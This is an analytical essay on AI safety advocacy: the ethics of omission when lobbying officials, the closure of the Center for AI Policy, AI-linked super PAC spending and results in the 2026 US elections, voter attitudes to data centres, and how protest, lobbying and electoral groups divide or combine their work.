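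His argument also applies only to an audience that can check the facts. An advocate will hear about her mistakes from the AI Security Institute but probably not from a backbencher, whether her demands are radical or moderate. ControlAI's numerical targets don't solve this. Miotti and colleagues say they can show a new graduate a metric and tell him to "make it go up". He will soon learn from it which explanations win signatures, but not which are accurate.

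### Lying, omitting, asking for less and changing one's mind

People in this argument often conflate four kinds of behaviour. The advocate in the Senate aide's office lies if she tells him she isn't worried about extinction. She omits something if she talks about hacking and lets him assume hacking is her main concern. She makes a modest request if she tells him her one-in-five estimate but asks only for incident reporting. She has changed her view to keep her access if, after three years of these meetings, she finds herself saying one in fifty without having learned anything new about AI.

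The dispute is about omission, since nobody in it defends lying. Alfour thinks a policy group that believes in extinction risk is being dishonest if it doesn't make this abundantly clear, whatever it gains by keeping quiet. His case therefore doesn't rest entirely on results, and he would presumably hold the same view with half as many signatures. Charbel-Raphael defends temporary omission because he wants advocates to earn trust before they explain the real risks. But an advocate who is helping an official can always find a reason to wait another month, and the official may change jobs in the meantime.

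Both camps ask for modest measures. Shlegeris does so openly, and he doesn't hide the danger, since Redwood's methods assume that a model may be working against its developers. ControlAI's British statement also makes a modest request. In the United States, the group backs the AI Kill Switch Act, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*. Soares's argument is about how to describe the danger, so an advocate can follow it and still request something small if she is clear that it is small.

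Nobody defends changing one's view to keep access, but it is the hardest of the four to detect because the person doing it believes what she says. Radicals suspect that moderates drift this way after years among company staff. As a precaution, an advocate could write down her estimate of the danger each year, with her reasons, and show it to somebody outside her field who doesn't depend on the same officials.

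ControlAI has itself faced a charge of omission, over a campaign it once ran against deepfakes. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called the campaign misleading and guessed that its real purpose was to slow AI down. Alfour answered that the harms were real, and he has said that the group's early campaigns on several subjects helped it get funding. Miotti responded to accusations of deception by listing occasions since 2023 when the group's leaders had talked publicly about extinction. The list shows that they weren't concealing their views, but someone who read only the deepfakes page might not have known about them.

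The Senate aide's visitor can avoid most of these problems by telling him about the one in five and asking for the reporting rule anyway. About half of the British politicians who heard the extinction argument from a stranger were willing to sign a mild statement afterwards, which suggests that advocates who make the argument lose less access than many fear. Losing an official does more harm when she has only a handful to talk to and can't replace one. Waiting until a second meeting to make the full argument is then easier to defend, provided she has decided in advance when she will stop waiting.

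### Why the Center for AI Policy closed

The Center for AI Policy was candid about the danger and asked for a great deal. In April 2024 it published a model bill that would create a federal office to license the most powerful AI systems, with the power to halt dangerous work in an emergency. It took the proposal to Congress openly. The organization ran out of money and closed a year later.

If candour had directly caused the centre's closure, congressional offices should have stopped meeting its staff, but there is little sign that they did. Green-Lowe expected the closure to damage the centre's relationships with Congress, which implies that it still had some. ControlAI, with about one member of staff, later got meetings with more than 90 congressional offices while asking for a worldwide ban. The comparison isn't exact, because those meetings took place after the centre had closed, when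 Washington was more nervous. Still, they make it hard to believe that Congress refuses to listen to anyone who mentions extinction.

Lack of funding was the immediate cause, though donors may also have objected to candour. Green-Lowe complained that donors preferred research to advocacy, and Alfour says potential donors often asked why ControlAI didn't do something less problematic. An outspoken group may therefore lose its donors before it loses access to lawmakers, and a group with few donors can't survive losing many of them. ControlAI had Tallinn's support, but the centre's usual backers had left and it didn't find replacements in time.

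Timing made this worse, because the centre was raising money just after Trump had revoked Biden's order, when the House was trying to block state AI laws and a federal licensing bill had no prospect of passing. A donor could reasonably have concluded that the money would do more good elsewhere. By September 2026, more than two years after the centre had put a licensing bill in front of Congress, dozens of lawmakers were promoting their own proposals, and Sanders and Casar had introduced a bill to require federal approval before companies deploy advanced AI.

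## The case for electoral spending, and how it fared in 2026

A legislator who wants stricter AI rules may keep quiet for fear that a super PAC would spend millions against her. Briefings and marches do little to ease that fear, but the people who run pro-safety super PACs think money can remove it.

They also want to elect candidates who already favour AI rules and to reward sitting members who took risks to support those rules. But protecting legislators who back the rules matters most to the theory, because it can influence legislators who never receive any money. When Public First Action announced its fundraising total in June, its co-founder Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, promised that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards", Axios reported.

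Suppose a state senator has a 5% chance of losing her next primary. She thinks that if she sponsors a strict AI bill, there is a 20% chance that a super PAC will attack her, which would raise her chance of losing to 30%. Sponsoring the bill then adds 5 percentage points to her risk (0.2 × 25), doubling it. If a friendly PAC promises to answer any attack, and she thinks its help would limit her chance of losing to 15% if she were attacked, sponsoring the bill adds only 2 points (0.2 × 10).

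A friendly PAC that promises to defend legislators spends money only when one is attacked, but the promise can reassure every legislator who believes it. Threats are economical for the same reason, since an industry group that ends one bill sponsor's career may frighten hundreds of other legislators while paying for only one race.

### Fairshake and its imitators

Fairshake showed in 2024 that electoral spending could work. Marketplace's *The rise of the pro-AI PAC* (2025) cites an estimate by the watchdog Public Citizen that the crypto industry supplied nearly half of all corporate money in that year's elections. Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator who had criticised crypto, lost his seat after the industry spent heavily against him. White (2026) recalls in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that Brian Armstrong, who runs the crypto exchange Coinbase, boasted that "being anti-crypto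 is a good way to end your career". Congress then passed a major law on stablecoins, which are crypto tokens tied to the value of a currency. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) presents the law as a result of Fairshake's spending, though President Trump had also campaigned as a supporter of crypto.

Leading the Future copied Fairshake's method and took on some of its staff. Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, used to be Fairshake's spokesman, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). The network has an arm for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, identified a weakness in the plan a year before the election. Few Americans own crypto, so few of them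 minded what Congress did about it, but AI was already angering voters in both parties.

Carson and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, founded Public First to counter Leading the Future. Gold (2025) covered both the launch and Leading the Future's first advertisements in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*. Anthropic said it donated because "vast resources" had gone to opponents of regulation and it did not want to "sit on the sidelines", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

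Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs a technology trade group, thinks the sequence began earlier. He told Rogelberg that investors set up Leading the Future because Anthropic had been supporting state AI laws (*Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, 2026). If he is right, lobbying for safety laws helped provoke the spending that Public First then had to counter.

### The Bores primary

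In November 2025 Leading the Future chose its first target, Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who had written New York's RAISE Act on AI safety. Bores was running in a crowded Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan, and Weigel thought he was far behind the leading candidates. Nathan Calvin of Encode later told Axios, in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, that Bores had been polling in single digits. Bores seemed to welcome the attack and said the industry sounded terrified of him.

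The first television advertisement against Bores was unusual because it was about AI. According to Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*, it accused him of letting "dysfunctional bureaucrats" regulate the technology, and said this would cost New York jobs and "fail to keep people safe". It also falsely claimed that groups funded by Sam Bankman-Fried were backing Bores. Bores had received donations from people in effective altruism, and Bankman-Fried had given money to effective altruist groups before his arrest. Joe Lonsdale, a Leading the Future donor who co-founded Bores's former employer Palantir, dismissed him as a "random legislator", Common Dreams reported.

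Leading the Future supported the final, weaker version of the RAISE Act but, according to CNBC, spent against Bores largely because he had pushed for a stronger one. That makes sense if the group wanted to warn other legislators, since defeating him could not change a law it already accepted.

The group spent a little over $8 million. Estimates of the AI money on Bores's side range from $13 million to $19 million, mainly because they count different committees. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) uses figures from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the technology writer Molly White. According to those figures, Public First's Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy PAC, spent $13 million, and pro-safety committees spent nearly $19 million in total. The newly launched Guardrails Alliance contributed $285,000 of that total. A Bloomberg article carried by NDTV Profit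 attributes $15 million to Public First.

Bores's backers therefore had more than twice as much to spend as Leading the Future. But Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, gave $10 million to help Micah Lasher, another Democrat in the race, according to Rogelberg. Including his gift, the two sides had about the same amount of money.

Lasher won on 23 June with 39% of the vote. Bores came second, a few thousand votes behind by Calvin's account. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a halt to new data centres, so the two candidates broadly agreed about AI. In his victory speech, Lasher told the two big AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you".

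Both camps had trouble claiming success. Calvin said the backlash against Leading the Future had taken Bores from obscurity to nearly winning a seat in Congress, and he noted that the group did not celebrate Bores's defeat. Vlasto said only that the group would keep supporting candidates who wanted a national framework. Bores said the race had shown that AI was no longer a minor issue. Kovacevich thought both sides had failed, because Leading the Future's spending had not kept a supporter of regulation out of Congress and Public First could not claim to have elected a champion.

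Kovacevich's verdict seems fair. Lasher had been the favourite, so the attack may not have changed the result. The help may not have achieved much either, since Bores might never have come close without the attack. A legislator who watched the race would learn that Public First keeps its promises but that its help may not be enough.

Protecting a legislator is expensive. By late June, pro-safety PACs had spent nearly $28 million across all their 2026 races, while the industry's side had spent $22 million, according to a Transformer count that Rogelberg cites. About two-thirds of the pro-safety money went to supporting Bores, and Public First could not spend that much on each of ten legislators at once.

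The attack also hurt Leading the Future. Greg Brockman dropped his planned second gift after OpenAI employees protested about the Bores race, NDTV Profit reported. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the group had named, distanced himself from it in October. In Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia won his race for the state Senate after resisting White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill and openly attacking AI super PACs, as Axios reported in June. A bill sponsor who saw both races might be less frightened than Leading the Future had hoped.

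### The November results

By early counts, ten of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won, including Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who had written state AI laws in Colorado and California. Public First spent $600,000 against the Republican whom Rutinel unseated, according to White. It also gave $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Several Republicans backed by Public First lost. Carson called the night "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

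Leading the Future's candidates won 41 of 48 races, with two still uncalled. Most were in safe seats, and the group did badly in riskier races. Its losing candidates included the Republicans Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, Aaron Flint in Montana and Senator Darline Graham in South Carolina. Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat, kept his seat in a hard-fought Florida district after the group spent over $300,000 on him in the primaries (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*).

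Guardrails Alliance opposed Buckhout, Flint and Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California, and all three lost. It spent $612,000 against Buckhout and $300,000 to support Angela Gonzalez-Torres, who beat Gomez. Its spending against Gomez and Flint is less certain. UA.News reports more than $1 million against the two together, while Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reports more than $1 million against each, though both were relaying the same TechCrunch article. Republicans lost close races across the country, so Buckhout and Flint might have lost anyway. That swing cannot explain the defeat of a Democratic incumbent, so Gomez's race is the best evidence that the alliance's spending mattered.

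### Reconciling the totals

The published figures for AI spending look contradictory, but they mostly measure different things.

| What the figure covers | Amount | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| Both main networks, congressional primaries | $50.7 million | Sledge, from federal filings |
| Leading the Future, primaries only | $27.4 million | TechCrunch, in UA.News |
| Leading the Future, whole cycle | At least $54 million | Bloomberg, in NDTV Profit |
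| Public First, whole cycle | More than $63 million | Public First, in NDTV Profit |
| All AI super PACs, 68 House and Senate seats | $79 million | Tech Influence Watch |
| Crypto and AI companies together | $250 million | White |

The two networks' whole-cycle totals add up to at least $117 million, far more than the $79 million that Tech Influence Watch found for all AI super PACs combined. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that $79 million figure and says Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election. With the primaries included, Leading the Future spent about $37 million on congressional races. The other $17 million or so it spent probably went to races for governor, including $2 million in Florida, and other political work.

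Public First's own total of $63 million has a bigger gap. If Leading the Future accounts for $37 million of the $79 million, at most $42 million remains for Public First and every other AI super PAC, so at least $21 million of Public First's total must be something else. The most likely explanation is policy advertising by its non-profit arm, which doesn't have to appear in federal records as spending on a candidate. None of these totals includes the money that Meta and Google put into state elections. Jenkins reports more than $20 million in such spending by August, most of it from those two companies.

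White reports that crypto and AI groups lost nine of 12 competitive races, but most of the money in those losses came from crypto. The groups spent $74.7 million on the losing side, including more than $64 million in crypto money to oppose Sherrod Brown's return to the Senate from Ohio. About $7 million of the total was AI money. Public First spent nearly $1 million of that in an Alabama primary on a Republican who lost in November.

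Committees linked to Leading the Future spent at least $4.1 million, and probably $4.8 million, on Graham in South Carolina, where he lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points two years earlier. Daily Caller News Foundation, citing WIRED, reports over $2 million from American Mission alone. White and Bloomberg both put the AI money at about $4.1 million. TechCrunch, Stan, and Miller and colleagues give $4.8 million, which includes spending by Building the Future, a new super PAC close to Leading the Future. Super PACs report their last purchases within a day or two, so the higher figure may include later filings.

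### Why win rates mislead

Leading the Future's candidates won 89% of the races with a known result (41 of 46), and Public First's won 59%. This gap doesn't show that Leading the Future spends its money better, because the groups' choice of candidates could explain it. Suppose that neither group changed any votes. If 38 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates were in safe seats, with a 98% chance of winning, and the other ten each had a 40% chance, it would expect about 41 winners (38 × 0.98 + 10 × 0.4). If Public First had eight candidates in safe seats and nine with a 25% chance, it would expect about ten (8 × 0.98 + 9 × 0.25). These splits are invented, but they give totals close to the actual results.

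Some PACs give modest sums to candidates who are almost certain to win, which earns the candidates' goodwill and improves the PACs' records. White calls this "back the winners". In 2024, 82% of the candidates endorsed by the crypto group Stand With Crypto had at least a 75% chance of winning beforehand. Leading the Future did much the same in the autumn. Sledge found that only 5% of the two AI networks' direct spending went to contested general elections.

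It was also a good year for Democrats, who won Senate races in Texas, Kansas and Iowa, so any group that had promised to support both parties was bound to back some Republicans who lost. In July, Public First had announced $15 million for a dozen Republicans. Most of the Republicans either AI camp supported in the closest races lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites, but their defeats reflect the Democrats' good year more than either camp's judgement.

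Spending is more likely to have an effect in primaries than in general elections. Many safe seats have competitive primaries, and voters can't choose by party label when every candidate belongs to the same party. In 2018, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on how people voted in general elections, but they did find effects in primaries. Leading the Future apparently agreed, telling TechCrunch that primary money did more to make a candidate known and to shape her views on AI.

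Its win rate there also overstates its success. On election night, White's *Election results* reviewed the primaries for 88 seats where crypto and AI groups had spent money. The groups got the result they wanted in 80 of them (91%), but only 72% of their money went to the winning side, because their larger bets failed more often. In the March primaries in Illinois, the two industries "spent big and lost often", according to Fortune (2026), although Leading the Future spent more than $1 million helping Melissa Bean win a nomination there.

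A fair test would compare each candidate who received money with a similar one who did not, matched for party, incumbency, the lean of the district and early polls. Even then, the comparison could mislead in either direction. PACs like to support candidates who are already winning, which makes money look effective, but they also support allies who are in trouble. Building the Future started spending on Graham when her seat looked in danger, and a careless analyst might conclude that its money caused her loss.

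A randomized experiment would better test whether the spending works. A PAC could list 40 primaries it cared about equally, pick 20 at random to fund, and compare its candidates' vote shares in the two groups. Counting wins would be too imprecise. If money raised a candidate's chance of winning from 50% to 60%, the funded group would be expected to win only two more races than the other, and luck alone would often produce a gap of three. PACs are unlikely to run this experiment because their donors want them to help the candidates they like best.

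Valerie Foushee's primary in North Carolina is the most plausible case of safety money deciding a result. Public First spent over $1.6 million on her, and she led a progressive challenger by roughly 1,000 votes, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). If the spending led about 500 voters to choose her over the challenger, it saved her seat, at about $3,200 per voter. But the gain for AI safety depends on how the challenger would have voted on AI, and she might have been just as strict.

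To test the protection theory, someone would have to check whether legislators who watched the Bores race later sponsored more or fewer AI bills than similar legislators who paid it no attention, since win rates don't measure how a race affects other legislators.

### What voters said about AI

The exit polls explain the November results better than the PACs' spending does. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that 23% of voters in an NBC poll said data centres were crucial to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a major factor. Two-thirds of voters told the same pollsters that AI would do society more harm than good. *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (PBS News, 2026) reports that the Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all campaigned against data centres.

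These figures seem to contradict a survey by Blue Rose Research, which Rogelberg reported in June. Its more than 6,000 respondents ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in importance, though no other issue had risen as much. The results differ partly because the questions did. Blue Rose compared AI with other problems, while the exit pollsters asked about data centres directly, and people who dislike something tend to agree that it mattered once a pollster mentions it. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) says data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, but that voters worried more about the economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy. AI had also been in the news for months by November, so it had probably become more important to voters since the summer.

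*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, an article by survey researchers in The Conversation, tried to separate opposition to data centres from ordinary party loyalty. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, people who opposed data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers allowed for party, ideology and demographics. This is a correlation, and some people may have turned against data centres because Trump praised them. When opponents gave reasons in their own words, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment and only 13% mentioned a broad distrust of AI and the industry.

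Voters' opposition to data centres may have achieved some of what Public First was trying to achieve, though it doesn't show that they support testing frontier models. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told Bloomberg that members of Congress will now be much more frightened of voters than of the industry's spending. If he is right, a legislator who wants to regulate AI needs less protection than she did in 2025, and most of that change came from voters whom no PAC had paid to persuade.

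Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, lost his election despite a late change of position on data centres. He had once said his state would be the "epicenter" of AI development, but announced a halt to data-centre permits as opposition grew. His Democratic opponent called it a pause "in name only".

### Who pays, and what voters see

Public First's most obvious weakness is its dependence on Anthropic. According to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, half of the group's $80 million came from the company. That share is probably too high, because when Public First announced the $80 million in June, Anthropic had given only its first $20 million, a quarter of the total. Its second $20 million, given in July, would have raised its share to about 40%.

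Anthropic's condition that none of its money influence an election is weaker than it seems. Under the usual 50% limit on a 501(c)(4)'s electoral spending, every dollar Anthropic pays for public education lets Public First Action spend nearly a dollar of other donors' money on candidates. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million directly to Public First's bipartisan PAC, and Anthropic executives and employees supplied much of the $3.4 million the PAC raised in the spring, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*.

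Carson answers that staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and X have donated too. Employees of rival companies have no obvious reason to advance Anthropic's interests, so their gifts suggest that many donors want stronger rules. But a company that sells frontier models is unlikely to keep funding a group that helps candidates who would ban those models. Bloomberg described both networks as unabashed promoters of AI. So PauseAI or ControlAI could not expect much from Public First, even if every candidate it backed won.

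The rest of the money is harder to trace. In the second quarter of 2026, Public First Action sent nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, the main committee supporting Bores. Public First Action doesn't publish its donors, so outsiders can't tell whose money that was or check whether Anthropic's condition was met. Leading the Future's non-profit can also keep its donors secret, but the secrecy is more awkward for a group that campaigns for transparency from AI companies.

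Jenkins reports that most of the advertisements don't mention AI either, including most of the more than 175 that the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, had collected from AI-funded committees by August. The Los Angeles Times reported that an advertisement for Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican whom Public First supported, quoted Trump saying that she would never let voters down. Texas Public Radio's *AI-aligned super PACs are pouring millions into Texas congressional races* (2026) reports that the committees' names are just as vague. The name of Defending Our Values PAC, which advertised in Texas, gives voters little reason to think that it belongs to an AI safety network.

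This may be good tactics, since an advertisement about jobs or Trump might win more votes, and the candidate knows who paid for it. Maloy has since introduced a bill on testing AI systems for nuclear risks. But voters learn nothing about AI from such advertisements, so this kind of spending can't raise the salience of AI safety. A member who won because of Trump's praise also has no reason to think her district wants rules for frontier AI.

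Campaign spending also does not always secure a candidate's loyalty. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida. Public First also ran advertisements for him and praised his apparent opposition to federal preemption. Donalds ended up supporting state AI rules. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of Leading the Future's main beneficiaries, said after the election that AI needed federal guardrails because it could "destroy our kids".

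A bill has to pass both chambers and avoid a veto, so a few grateful members may be enough to delay or weaken it. Leading the Future can therefore tolerate some disloyalty from the members it supported, while Public First needs more than a majority to pass a bill. Even if Leading the Future's 41 wins do little to prove that its money decides elections, 41 members of Congress will probably take its calls because of them.

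### Whether AI safety becomes a Democratic cause

After November, a Republican strategist could easily conclude that strict AI rules help Democrats. Senator Jon Ossoff, who won re-election in Georgia and may run for president, accused tech billionaires of building bunkers while warning of extinction. Greg Casar, who leads the House progressives, wants the new Democratic majority to make protecting Americans from "AI billionaires" its first priority. Shaunna Thomas, one of the two Democratic operatives who founded Guardrails Alliance, blamed the Trump administration and Republicans for siding with the tech industry. If Republicans come to see AI safety as an attack on their party, they will have a reason to oppose even rules they once liked.

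This would be a serious problem for legislation. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election that an AI law needs 60 votes in the Senate and that Trump can veto it. A movement that helps Democrats win seats but loses its Republican allies may make a federal law less likely.

Public First has tried to avoid partisanship by having a Republican co-founder and a Republican PAC. It announced its $15 million for Republican members shortly after the Bores primary, when critics might have taken it for a Democratic group. Stewart argues that protecting children, defending workers and keeping advanced technology from China "are not partisan issues". Carson went further after the election, telling Miller and colleagues that politicians in both parties will have to be critical of the tech industry in 2028.

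Polls partly support him. In the August survey, 52% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats opposed data centres in their communities, and most Republicans said the same in exit polls. But they still mostly voted Republican. A senator whose voters dislike data centres but re-elect her anyway has little reason to change her mind about AI.

Supporting both parties is awkward. Soon after Leading the Future hired a Democratic operative, a person close to Trump's thinking called it "a slap in the face" to the president, according to Popular Information. Public First has the opposite problem, since Democratic donors who gave to stop the AI industry might well question the $960,000 it spent on a Republican in an Alabama primary. Several Republicans it backed also lost, which leaves it with fewer allies in the party whose votes it most needs.

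### Cheaper electoral work

Groups without millions of dollars to spend can publish a scorecard of how legislators voted, ask candidates to sign a pledge, or send volunteers to knock on doors. There is little evidence yet on how well any of these methods works for AI safety, but other causes have used all three for decades.

The best-known pledge is a promise not to raise taxes, run by Americans for Tax Reform, a conservative group, and signed by most Republicans in Congress. It costs very little to run, but signatories keep their word because Republican primary voters care about taxes and an opponent would remind them of a broken promise. A pledge to test frontier models would not have that force while few people vote on the issue. The League of Conservation Voters' environmental scorecard, published since the 1970s, also depends on readers who care about a low score. A scorecard on AI would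 at least let reporters quickly find out what a member has done, which the PACs' advertisements rarely mention.

Volunteer work doesn't depend on salience in the same way, because volunteers can concentrate on people who already agree with them. Field experiments have generally found that a doorstep conversation raises turnout by a few percentage points. Suppose 200 volunteers each talk to 100 of a candidate's supporters before a primary, and each conversation makes the person 3 points more likely to vote. The candidate gains 600 votes, which is more than half of Foushee's margin, though not enough to overturn it, and the campaign pays only for leaflets and a coordinator. It would be hard to find 200 people in one congressional district who will give up their weekends for AI safety, given that the September march in San Francisco drew about two dozen.

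## The case for combining the strategies

A campaign that needs 200 people to knock on doors would most easily find them among those who already march or write to their representatives. A lobbyist who wants a clause on testing would get further if those volunteers had first made voters care about testing. Many advocates conclude that protest, lobbying and electoral work depend on one another.

Supporters of combining the strategies argue that protest makes AI a more prominent public issue, which leads legislators to look for a way to respond. Insider lobbyists then give them draft legislation that addresses the public's concern. When the industry attacks the legislators who voted for it, sympathetic donors fund campaigns to defend them, and their colleagues see that they kept their seats.

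Each step depends on an assumption. Protest helps the insiders only if legislators connect it with the danger that the draft addresses. Protesters angry about data centres, for example, may get a law on that issue alone. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) cites research which found that campaigns on civil rights, climate and gun rights put issues on the political agenda, but that doesn't settle what the law will say. It also cites a count of nearly 300 American interest groups that won a measurable policy change after 1945. That count leaves out groups that tried and failed.

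The drafting step depends on insiders having a text ready, and still having access, when public attention arrives. Alarm can fade within weeks, so an advocate who starts drafting after an accident may be too late. The electoral step depends on legislators believing that a friendly PAC will save them from defeat, which is harder to believe now that Bores has lost. It also depends on the PAC's donors wanting the same law as the marchers, which is doubtful for Public First's main donor, Anthropic.

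### Three meanings of "combine"

One organisation can do the protest, lobbying and electoral work itself. Several organisations can coordinate by agreeing in advance on a demand, a date or a division of labour. Or several can act independently and happen to help one another, even if they dislike each other.

All three happen in AI safety. PauseAI's national groups both protest and lobby. In Germany, PauseAI works closely with ControlAI. People from both attended an event at the Bundestag, the German parliament, in mid-2026, one of its organisers said in the LessWrong discussion of *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*. A French example from the same discussion seems to have been unplanned. PauseAI publicly challenged Luc Julia, a prominent French sceptic about AI risk, and one commenter thinks Julia lost credibility as a result. The commenter added that an organisation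 like CeSIA, which depends on officials' trust, would have found it difficult to challenge him publicly.

Evidence for one of these arrangements is often weak evidence for another. For example, many successful movements have contained both radicals and reformers. This is a reason to want several kinds of group, but it doesn't show that a donor should fund one group to do everything or require rival groups to coordinate regularly.

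### One organisation doing both

Joep Meindertsma, PauseAI's founder, says that protests are a small part of what the group does and that "invisible volunteer lobbying" produced most of its results. He has spent far more of his own time emailing and meeting politicians and journalists than on protests, and he built a tool to help volunteers write to their representatives. He thinks the two activities work well in one organisation because protests attract volunteers, who then lobby, and make the group's name recognisable, which helps it get meetings. He points out that Greenpeace has worked this way for decades. *Explaining the joke*, by a PauseAI member, also says that most of the group's actions are public education and lobbying.

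Volunteers' experiences give Meindertsma some support. A founding director of PauseAI Australia, a maths teacher with no political connections, started contacting politicians in early 2025 and found that direct communication worked. In Tasmania, one letter from a volunteer persuaded an MP to offer a meeting. PauseAI says its German group has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag. These examples show that volunteers can get meetings, but not that the meetings lead to laws. PauseAI also could not count participants in its campaigns until 2026, so Meindertsma was probably relying on his own impressions.

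Greenpeace shows that governments will deal with an organisation that also embarrasses them. But its income of hundreds of millions of euros a year lets it employ separate scientists, lobbyists and ships' crews. PauseAI has a much smaller budget, so the volunteer who plans a march may also have to brief the MP.

PauseAI's current leaders have moved some way from their founder's view. Da Rui and Fournes borrow a scheme from Bill Moyer, an American activist who thought movements need four roles and tend to stall when one is missing. Citizens treat the concern as normal, rebels defy authority, change agents organise the majority and reformers work inside institutions. Da Rui and Fournes admit that the scheme is a rule of thumb. They describe PauseAI as a change agent and would leave most briefing to reformers such as ControlAI, though PauseAI's German group still has its own lobbyist.

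### Separate groups with different jobs

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, has made the fullest case for a division of labour. In *AI is on the march. Is the AI safety movement ready?*, Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel (2025) concluded that most AI safety advocacy was slow, led by experts and cut off from the public. They thought social movements might suit AI particularly well because the technology changes so fast and unpredictably. Leicht cites the same rapid, unpredictable change but concludes that a movement couldn't keep up with it.

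Cathy Rogers told Transformer that AI safety could learn "strategic and tactical diversity" from climate campaigners. Some of them try to change how the public thinks, while others run local campaigns, buy shares in energy companies to pressure them from within, or help elect green candidates. They disagree about a lot, but they all want to slow and reverse global warming. AI campaigners have no common goal like this. Rogers suggested that the groups meet regularly to look for one, though she wasn't sure they would find it. The partners in the October walkout later agreed on a freeze, at least as a slogan.

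*Where is the AI safety movement?* (2025), which Social Change Lab also wrote, for Waging Nonviolence, lists five things a movement needs: shared grievances, a triggering event, leaders with a compelling story, resources, and a political system open to change. Few groups could supply all five. A protest group can voice a grievance, but an insider is more likely to notice that a committee chair has become willing to act. But the essay's examples suggest that groups can win without much unity. Google's employees protested until the company left Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI with drones, and Hollywood's writers later held a separate strike over AI-generated scripts.

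Animal-welfare campaigners have much more experience of dividing the work. A "bad cop" group threatens a food company with a public campaign, while a "good cop" group offers the company advice and praises it if it improves. Elmore's example is Tyson, the American meat producer. The Humane League attacked Tyson on social media while the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to conventional meat, celebrated Tyson's investment in a start-up that grows meat from cells.

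Open Philanthropy's *In defense of the certifiers* describes a similar relationship between campaigners and the bodies that certify farms for good treatment of animals. If a certifier raises its standards too quickly, farms leave for a competitor with a laxer label. But campaigners can press shops to drop the cruellest products, as most British retailers have done with eggs from caged hens. The certifier can then raise its standards without losing as many farms.

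Thorbjørn Schiønning, who co-founded the charity Anima International and has negotiated with companies for more than 15 years, thinks this pairing rarely works so well. A company under pressure can choose to talk only to the gentler group. One fast-food giant said it had chosen "a single external strategic partner" for each part of its sustainability strategy. The gentler group may then become what he calls a free bodyguard, because the company can point to its meetings with the group while changing very little. If the group openly helps the campaigners instead, the company stops trusting it. The two groups also have to spend time settling their disagreements.

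Schiønning prefers to have one group both advise and campaign, an approach he calls "fair cop". When a large retailer quietly narrowed its promise to stop selling eggs from caged hens, his charity sent 42 emails over nine months to get the promise restored. It reminded the retailer how often the charity had publicly praised the promise, warned of the embarrassment if the story came out, and approached the global headquarters through a partner charity. The retailer restored the promise. A group that only campaigned would have had no record of praise to cite, while a purely advisory group might have been unwilling to make threats.

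Schiønning described another Anima International success on *How I Learned to Love Shrimp*, a podcast about animal advocacy. The Norwegian chicken industry agreed to phase out fast-growing breeds by the end of 2027, which will affect over 70 million birds a year. He also explained why threatening a big campaign can backfire. These are a participant's accounts of his own victories. He also says that hundreds of companies have missed their deadlines for going cage-free, apparently because they no longer fear campaigners enough. Trazzi would have the same problem if a chief executive signed his conditional pledge and then didn't keep it.

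AI companies will probably be harder to influence than food companies. A supermarket can change its egg supplier and keep selling eggs, but protesters are asking OpenAI to stop improving its main product. The comparison with food companies fits governments better. A ministry that wants to appear active on AI could invite a polite research group to four meetings a year, refuse to see PauseAI, and cite the meetings whenever journalists ask about its work.

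### What breaks a combination

Shared donors are the most obvious weakness, because opponents can use them to treat separate groups as one operation. According to Leicht, senior officials in the Trump administration watch where AI safety money goes and readily dismiss advice they can link to the field's main donors. He names no officials, but David Sacks publicly attacked those donors when he was Trump's AI adviser, so the claim is believable.

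Leicht thinks the field's origins explain the overlap. Few people took AI risk seriously in 2021, and his *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch* recounts that those who did relied on very few funders, most notably Open Philanthropy. In *The Flood*, he adds that Washington still has only a handful of AI safety advocacy groups and that one narrow school of tactical thinking dominates them. If he is right, an official may regard two groups as the same people even if they have separate offices and never speak to each other.

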